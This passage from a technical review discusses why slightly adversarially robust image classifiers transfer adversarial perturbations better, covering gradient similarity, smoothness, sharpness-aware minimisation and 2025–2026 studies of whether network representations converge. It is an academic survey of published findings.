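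To fool the source, a perturbation must move at least $c_F$ along the source's gradient, even if the curvature is as favorable to the attack as possible. A smoother source limits how much curvature can reduce this distance, so $c_F$ is larger and the bound is higher. For the destination, moving $c_G$ along its gradient is enough to fool it even if the curvature is unfavorable, so a small $c_G$ makes transfer easier.

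Suppose that the budget is 1, every perturbation fools the source, and each network has an error rate of 5%. Then $c_F$ is at most 1, since a perturbation of length 1 cannot move further than that in any direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that $c_G$ is small, so take it to be zero. With $c_F$ at its maximum, the bound becomes

$$P \ge 0.9-\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}},$$

which is above zero only if $S_{\min}$ exceeds about 0.6. A minimum similarity of 0.8 would guarantee a transfer rate of 27%, and 0.9 would guarantee 45%. A smaller $c_F$ or a larger $c_G$ makes the requirement stricter.

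Real networks fall far short of this. Zhang and colleagues measured an average gradient similarity of 0.141 between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10, so the minimum is at most 0.141. With similarity this low, the bound guarantees nothing. It can help researchers choose which quantities to measure, but only the measurements can support the explanation.

A cosine similarity of 0.141 is still far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values. It may also be enough for transfer. A perturbation of 16/255 in $\ell_\infty$ has an $\ell_2$ length of up to 3.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, and 14% of that is about 0.5. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network directly with changes of that length, its accuracy fell to zero. This rough estimate fits the 90.6% success rate that Zhang and colleagues report for untargeted perturbations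 of 16/255 on VGG16. But it assumes that the gradients keep their directions over the whole distance, which depends more on smoothness as the perturbation gets longer.

Whether smoothness raises transfer depends on the networks' gradients. *TRS* found that smooth networks with dissimilar gradients are guaranteed to show little transfer, because their gradients stay dissimilar further from the image.

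### Why gradient similarity might fall

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline in similarity to a change in the training data. Natural images are thought to lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values, and adversarial perturbations can move them off it. A larger ε allows more images to leave the surface. A network trained on those images has learned from a different distribution than the destination network, so its gradients should match the destination's less well.

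To test whether a shift in the data has this effect, they trained source models with four common methods that alter the training set. Cutout hides part of each image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. Label smoothing moves some of the label's probability from the true class to the others. Similarity to VGG16 fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, and about 0.035 with mixup and CutMix. Transfer mostly fell too. At a budget of 16/255, even light use of CutMix reduced the success rate of targeted perturbations on VGG16 from 53.5% to 14.9%.

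These results support the claim that training on altered data lowers gradient similarity. They are weak evidence for the off-manifold explanation, because label smoothing had a large effect without changing any images. The first account explains the decline more simply. If a very robust source ignores cues that the destination uses, those cues disappear from the source's gradient.

The decline is also tiny at the small ε values that matter most for the peak. Training the ResNet-18 with an ε of 0.01, roughly equivalent to 0.07 on a 224-pixel image, lowered its similarity to the standard VGG16 by only 0.002.

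### Better sources without adversarial examples

If the benefit comes from smoothness, other ways of making a network smoother should also improve it as a source. Zhang and colleagues tried four. Two penalise the network's response to pixel changes, one through the size of the loss gradient, $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$, and the other through the gradients of all the class scores. A third penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

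The fourth, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the image:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta'),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\rho$ sets how far the weights may move. All four methods generally made the source smoother, especially the two that penalise responses to pixels.

The table shows the results for ResNet-18 sources on CIFAR-10, with a standard VGG16 as the destination. The last two columns give the success of targeted perturbations at two attack budgets. The similarity given for adversarial training is at an ε of 0.01.

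| Training of the source | Gradient similarity | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 12.7% | 53.5% |
| Adversarial, small ε | 0.139 | 18.6% | 74.6% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 20.6% | 86.7% |
| Penalty on the class-score gradients | 0.185 | 30.3% | 88.9% |
| Penalty on the weight gradient | 0.153 | 15.5% | 67.2% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 25.2% | 90.9% |
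| SAM and class-score penalty | 0.219 | 32.9% | 97.5% |

The loss-gradient penalty raised attack success at the larger budget by 33 points without raising gradient similarity. This is the clearest evidence that a source model can improve without giving the attack a better initial direction. The results for SAM show that similarity also matters. On CIFAR-10, SAM made networks less smooth than the loss-gradient penalty did, but attacks transferred better from them in 23 of 24 comparisons across destinations, budgets, and targeted and untargeted attacks.

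On ImageNette the order changed, and SAM did worse than the same penalty in 21 of 24 comparisons. Slight adversarial training still worked well there at the largest budget. Targeted perturbations from the adversarially trained source succeeded on MobileNetV2 in 88.3% of cases, compared with 52.4% for SAM and 19.5% for standard training.

A ViT trained with SAM was also a better source than a standard ViT. Its untargeted perturbations succeeded 41–75% of the time on six ImageNet destinations, compared with 24–50% for the standard ViT. SAM may not account for the whole difference, because the standard ViT had also been pretrained on a larger dataset and trained with strong data augmentation, which Zhang and colleagues suspect makes ordinary transformers poor sources.

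They also calculated how well smoothness and similarity predict success across sources, separately for each destination and budget. Together, the two properties accounted for 69–92% of the variation. Similarity usually had the stronger correlation, but on CIFAR-10, smoothness's correlation rose and similarity's fell as the attack budget grew. This fits their explanation, since gradients have less room to change over a short distance. It also fits the earlier finding that slight robustness helps less at small budgets, though the example with 100 cues explained that finding without smoothness.

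### Comparing the explanations

The two accounts largely agree about large ε, since a source that no longer uses a destination's features will also have a less similar gradient. They differ on why transfer initially rises as ε increases from zero.

In the 100-cue example, a network's gradient points along its list of weights. Gradient similarity is therefore 0 between networks A and B, which use different cues, and 0.32 between either of them and the network that spreads its weight over all the cues. If slight robustness improves transfer by making the source use more of the destinations' features, gradient similarity should rise. Zhang and colleagues found that it stayed flat or fell while transfer rose, so better transfer alone doesn't prove that the source shares more features with the destination.

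This doesn't refute the first account, because gradient similarity is an imperfect measure of shared features. It compares only the directions of steepest change at an unaltered image, so the features that respond most strongly dominate it. If slight adversarial training removed some cues the destination shares and others it lacks, the two effects on gradient similarity could cancel.

Smoothness also depends partly on which features a network uses. Return to the 100 cues and suppose that the network turns its score into a probability $q$ for "cat" with the usual logistic function. The dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian is then

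$$q(1-q)\,\|w\|_2^2.$$

If the weights add up to 1, as before, a network with 100 equal weights is ten times as smooth at an unaltered image of a cat as a network with 10. So a network could become smoother because it uses more cues.

The success of other training methods doesn't settle the matter either. When ε is small, adversarial training is nearly the same as adding a penalty to the loss of ε times the size of its gradient, the first penalty in the table, so that penalty would discard fragile features too. SAM is a more independent test because it doesn't perturb images, but it raised gradient similarity along with transfer. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a SAM network behaves like an average of many networks. Such an average would tend to keep what those networks have in common, so shared features would again explain the transfer.

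Some results are hard to explain by the source's smoothness alone. The ResNet-18 trained with an ε of 0.01 had a gradient similarity of 0.139 with the standard VGG16 but 0.178 with an adversarially trained one. The source is equally smooth in both comparisons, so the slightly robust networks seem to share something that the standard one lacks. Smoothness also does not explain why very robust destinations need more robust sources than standard destinations do.

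The 2021 search used random resizing, blurred gradients and momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. All three average out some of the source's local irregularities, yet a slightly robust source still transferred far better. This suggests that roughness doesn't explain the whole gain, though it may explain part of it, because these techniques don't smooth the loss in every direction.

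The two explanations also differ on why robust networks do well on new tasks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to widely shared features. Zhang and colleagues cite Xu and others (2022), who argued that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new tasks, and that the benefit comes from adversarial training's regularising effect, which favours simpler or smoother functions.

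Newer work considers superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by having them share units. Changing one feature then disturbs others, in a pattern that may depend on the network's initial weights. If so, perturbations that exploit this interference would transfer poorly between networks, and a little robustness might improve transfer by reducing the interference. The 2026 paper *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, discussed earlier, uses synthetic data. To extend the idea to transfer, researchers would need to measure interference in image networks at several small values of ε and check whether it falls where transfer rises.

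### Could smoothness explain the inversion results?

Representation inversion also relies on a gradient search through the source, so smoothness could affect it similarly. In a rough network, the search may match the target's representation with a small change that exploits irregularities peculiar to that network. A smoother source has fewer such irregularities, so the search has to change the image in ways that other networks are more likely to respond to. Representation transfer could then improve even if the source had learned no additional shared features. The bound on class transfer doesn't cover this case because it concerns losses and labels.

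Smoothness can't account for all the inversion results, because in the STIR measurements of Nanda and colleagues, the robust source did worse on a standard network than a standard source did. But that robust source was trained with a large ε, so the result is little evidence about small values of ε.

A cleaner test would compare the networks without searching on the source. One could measure CKA at several small values of ε on photographs chosen to separate features that usually occur together, such as photographs of cats with their tails hidden. Another option is model stitching, which needs no altered images. A third test would make the perturbations on an unrelated network and check whether the slightly robust network and the standard one change their representations in the same way. The slightly robust network's smoothness would still affect how far its own representations move, but it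 could not make the perturbations more transferable.

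## 2025 and 2026: retests on predictions, other datasets and larger models

In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues retested the modified universality hypothesis of Jones and colleagues. They found that robust networks' predictions match less often as training ε rises, even where their representations become more similar. Meanwhile, other groups have examined a similar claim that ordinary networks converge as they grow larger and more capable.

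### Agreement between predictions

Klabunde and colleagues compared convolutional networks on three datasets. They used seven architectures on the full ImageNet1k, four on ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes, and seven on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks at ε = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3, but went no higher than 1 on CIFAR-10. Every comparison paired two architectures trained on the same data at the same ε. This gives six pairs on ImageNet100. On ImageNet1k it gives 21 pairs at most values of ε, but only 10 at 0.25 and 15 at 0.5, because some networks are missing.

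The agreement rate is the share of images that two networks assign to the same class. A second measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities the networks give to all classes. If two networks both classify an image as a dog, one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%, they agree fully on the first measure but not on the second.

On ordinary images, average agreement fell as ε rose. The second measure showed no convergence either, and its values varied more between pairs at higher ε.

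Lower accuracy explains some of the fall in agreement, because two networks that make more mistakes have more chances to differ. The table lists the accuracies, and its last column shows how often two networks of average accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent.

| Networks | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest | Agreement with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet1k, ε = 0 | 75.6% | 69.8%, 77.9% | 57% |
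| ImageNet1k, ε = 3 | 63.0% | 53.1%, 69.7% | 40% |
| ImageNet100, ε = 0 | 81.3% | 79.0%, 83.3% | 66% |
| ImageNet100, ε = 3 | 70.5% | 66.5%, 76.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0 | 88.0% | 81.5%, 94.2% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 69.7% | 57.5%, 86.1% | 50% |

The networks' accuracies also spread out, which lowers the maximum possible agreement. The least and most accurate standard networks on ImageNet1k could agree on between 48% and 92% of images. At ε = 3, the same two architectures could agree on between 23% and 83%.

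Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below the maximum possible at the networks' accuracy, so lower accuracy did not force it to fall as far as it did. However, agreement rose relative to the range between the minimum and maximum possible. They give this rise little weight because the minimum is unrealistic. It requires the networks to be right on as few of the same images as possible and never to make the same mistake. Robust networks clearly don't all give the same answers, so they are not universal in the strict sense. But the fall in agreement doesn't show that robustness itself makes networks diverge, because less accurate networks would agree less anyway.

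### Four measures of representation

Jones and colleagues had relied mainly on CKA and used only ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues added three measures, all applied to the representation layer:

- **Procrustes** rotates or reflects one network's set of representations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance.
- **Jaccard similarity** finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, and divides the number of images on both lists by the number on either.
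- **Representation topology divergence (RTD)** links images at ever greater distances and compares how clusters and loops form in the two networks.

The Jaccard measure is the strictest about local detail. If two networks share five of an image's ten neighbours, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

On ImageNet1k, similarity rose with ε on all four measures, so the earlier finding was probably not an artefact of CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the Jaccard score had a statistically significant rank correlation with ε. Similarity was high throughout on ImageNet100, which may have left little room for it to rise, but it was not high throughout on CIFAR-10.

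The CIFAR-10 result is a weak test of the hypothesis because many of the networks performed poorly, and poorly trained networks may differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 0.5 classified 78.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.8% for the one that Ilyas and colleagues trained with the same architecture and ε. One ImageNet1k network, a DenseNet-161 trained at ε = 1, has a similar problem. Its accuracy was 60.1% on unaltered images and 13.3% under attack, while the same architecture trained at ε = 3 reached 66.1% and 62.7%. Six of the 21 comparisons at ε = 1 include that network.

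Klabunde and colleagues then repeated the comparison on inverted images. On ImageNet1k, they inverted each network on 10,000 target images and gave the resulting images to both networks in a pair. Representations now became more similar as ε increased on all three datasets. Predictions also became more similar on ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10, the reverse of the result on ordinary images.

This supports Jones and colleagues' finding, but part of the rise may again arise because inversion on robust networks overwrites more of the seed image. Klabunde and colleagues' appendix also lists only three inversion steps, compared with 2,000 in the earlier work. If these were single gradient steps, the match to the target may have been loose, and looser in some networks than in others.

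### Where the disagreement arises

On ImageNet1k, robust networks have more similar representations than standard networks do, but their predictions agree less often. This needs an explanation, because the representation layer feeds directly into the linear classifier.

Average similarity could hide a group of images that the networks represent very differently. To check, Klabunde and colleagues took the networks with ε = 3 and separated the images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and RTD gave slightly higher similarity for the images on which the networks disagreed. The Jaccard score was lower for these images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour in ten.

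They concluded that the cause must lie in the classifiers. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a tiny difference in representation can change a close decision. Suppose one network scores a picture 5.1 for "husky" and 5.0 for "malamute", and another reverses those scores. Their answers differ, but the difference would have little effect on a general measure of similarity. If disagreements are mostly close calls like this, the images involved need not have unusual representations.

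In a second, more direct experiment, Klabunde and colleagues removed the classifiers from the ε = 3 networks, froze everything else, and trained new linear classifiers for 30 epochs on the ordinary ImageNet training set. The new classifiers agreed with each other more than the original robust classifiers or standard networks did, even though they were less accurate and less robust than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included the ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

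The representations of robust networks can thus support more consistent predictions than the networks make. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge, because earlier layers tend to settle first and the classifiers receive similar inputs only late in training.

But the experiment also changed several other things. The original classifiers learned from adversarial images while the layers below them were still changing. The new ones learned from ordinary images, with those layers fixed and a different optimiser. Training new classifiers on adversarial images would show whether the type of image matters. Giving the standard networks new classifiers in the same way would show whether the gain is specific to robust representations.

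### Equal robustness and the 2021 claim

These comparisons all pair networks trained with the same ε, so they don't test the 2021 claim that one slightly robust network resembles many standard ones. The smallest non-zero ε was 0.25. On ImageNet, this is within the slight range but above the value of about 0.1 that worked best for most convolutional destinations in 2021. On CIFAR-10, it allows the same average change per colour value as an ε of 1.75 on a 224-pixel image, so none of the robust CIFAR-10 networks was slightly robust in the sense used here.

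The networks released by Salman and colleagues would allow a closer test. One could compare their ResNet-50s, trained at ten values of ε, with standard networks of other architectures, using the same four measures on ordinary images. A peak in similarity near ε = 0.1 would support the 2021 claim without any search through the source network.

### Do ordinary networks converge as they grow?

Springer and colleagues argued in 2021 that standard networks often share few features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued nearly the opposite about more capable networks, proposing that networks with different architectures, objectives and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

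They measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in two networks, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models represent photographs of places, and grouped the models by how well they did on other visual tasks. The more capable models' representations were more similar to one another than those of the weaker models.

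One reason Huh and colleagues propose is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. This closely resembles Jones and colleagues' argument about robust networks, in which the constraint is an adversary rather than additional tasks. Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the best available representation, and that all networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

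They worked out a case in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two representations is

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a)$ is how often $x_a$ occurs, $P(x_a\mid x_b)$ is how often it occurs near $x_b$, and $c$ is a constant. If boats appear in 10% of scenes but in 40% of scenes near a beach, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4. When every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for both, so an image network and a text network arrive at the same similarities.

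Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. The formula also leaves open how a network responds to adversarial examples, because it fixes only the similarities between inputs that occur in the data, and these altered images never do. Two networks could represent every natural photograph alike and still rely on different fragile cues, as the ear and tail detectors did when every cat had both. Convergence on ordinary images is therefore compatible with low overlap in the 2021 tests.

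The measured convergence was also far from complete. The score between vision and language networks rose with capability but reached only 0.16 (chance was about 0.01), so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched.

### Calibrating the evidence for convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the trend to the way researchers measured it. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. If two networks produced independent random noise in $d$ units each for $n$ images, their linear CKA would be about $d/(n+d)$. With 2,048 units, this is 0.67 for 1,024 images and 0.17 for 10,000. Real representations usually vary along fewer independent directions, so the score expected by chance is lower. Deeper networks also have an advantage when researchers compare all pairs of layers and report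 the best match.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the correspondence between the two networks' inputs many times and computed the score after each shuffle. If 95% of the shuffled scores lie below $\tau$ and the real score is $s$, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language network's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between mutual nearest neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

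A similar shuffle could supply the baseline missing from the 2021 cosine similarities. Comparing each altered image with targets other than its own would show how much of CLIP's 0.613 was due to pairing images with their own targets. Researchers could also use calibration to check the ImageNet1k results of Klabunde and colleagues. The networks compared at different values of ε have the same width, but adversarial training may change how many directions their representations use.

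In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues dispute the conclusion that only local relationships converge. They argue that Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores exact distances with global measures that depend on them. They used a global measure that also ignores exact distances, the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items. The trees of vision and language networks shared more links as the networks became more capable, even after calibration.

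Agreement weakened when they required the distances to match as well. They weighted each shared link by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and $\tau$ here sets the tolerance. Two lengths that differ by 10% get a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, but less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$. The stricter settings therefore demand near-identical distances, and low scores there say little about whether two networks have similar features.

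The measured overlap also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million images and captions. A vision network and a language network shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the finer detail differently.

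*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a split between representations and behaviour in language models, similar to the one in robust image networks. Across models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, representations were most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models had a higher average CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so architecture alone can produce much of the similarity.

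### Overlap between current vision networks

The comparisons between vision networks are more relevant to the 2021 claim, and they show much higher agreement. As a control, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of networks that take the same type of input. These included DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or text, and CLIP's image encoder. Such pairs still shared between 35% and 62% of their nearest neighbours in the larger collections.

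They also ranked all pairs of ImageNet images by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.95 between vision networks from the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3, which they count as different families. Both DINO networks learned without labels, so the 0.82 is weak evidence about the effect of the training objective.

Ordinary networks with quite different objectives can therefore organise natural images in broadly similar ways. This weakens the claim that standard networks generally have little in common, at least for current large models. However, this was not a repeat of the 2021 test, because the images were unaltered and features that occur together can still inflate the agreement.

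Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, give a more detailed account of what networks share. They studied 162 vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers trained with labels, with captions and without either. For each model, they computed the similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects and broke those similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. They then matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models, and scored each dimension by how closely it resembled its counterparts in the other models.

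After correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the analysis on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from a perfect match. Most models (80%) had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. A model's architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which of its dimensions were widely shared.

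People looked at the images with the largest weights on each dimension and judged what the images had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. The widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects into meaningful categories, such as animals or food. The less shared ones still accounted for just as much of a model's similarity structure.

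This looks like the common-core account of the 2021 results, in which all standard networks share some features and each has others of its own. It also fits the suggestion by Springer and colleagues that different networks may learn different subsets of the available fragile features, some of them hard for people to recognise. But Mahner and colleagues did not measure how easily a small perturbation changes each dimension. Repeating their analysis on networks trained at increasing ε would show whether slight adversarial training removes the dimensions found in only one network and keeps the shared ones.

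The objective may still matter for some features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for common concepts across several vision networks and found some that appeared only in DINOv2, including cues to depth, perspective and the corners of solid objects. SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions, had its own concepts that responded both to an object and to text about it. An ImageNet classifier trained to be slightly robust might lack such features because predicting its labels doesn't require them.

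### Robust sources with other training objectives

The 2021 experiments used CLIP only as a destination. The reverse test would be to train an image–text or self-supervised encoder with a small ε and use it as the source. If its images transferred to ordinary classifiers and to other encoders, the result would depend much less on ImageNet's labels. No published experiment of this kind has been found.

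Several studies come close to testing whether different networks use the same information. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) inverted the representations of adversarially trained CLIP encoders. Different random starting points produced different images for the same target, some of them mirrored, but all preserved its content. Giving such images to other networks would test this directly.

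Most robust CLIP encoders are also too robust for the comparison. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) used encoders trained with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 2/255, which permits an $\ell_2$ change of about 3 on a 224-pixel image. They were targets for perturbations meant to work on any image. The encoders remained vulnerable to perturbations measured in $\ell_2$, so their $\ell_\infty$ training gave them only incomplete protection in that norm.

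Model metamers are different images that a network represents alike, and they offer some evidence from networks trained without labels. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, examined both supervised and unsupervised networks. People often could not recognise the metamers from late layers, and other networks tended to recognise the ones that people could. Klabunde and colleagues also cite this work for the finding that adversarial training helps networks recognise each other's metamers. The metamers that people could not recognise suggest that networks trained without labels also ignore changes that matter to other observers.

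A later metamer study gives a reason to vary the source's architecture as well as its objective. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made each image using several networks in turn, so that it had to suit all of them. Groups of robust convolutional networks produced natural-looking images that were easy to recognise. Images from groups of robust transformers also looked natural but scored low on recognition. Robust networks of different architectures may therefore be insensitive to different changes. Klabunde and colleagues could not test this because all their networks were convolutional.
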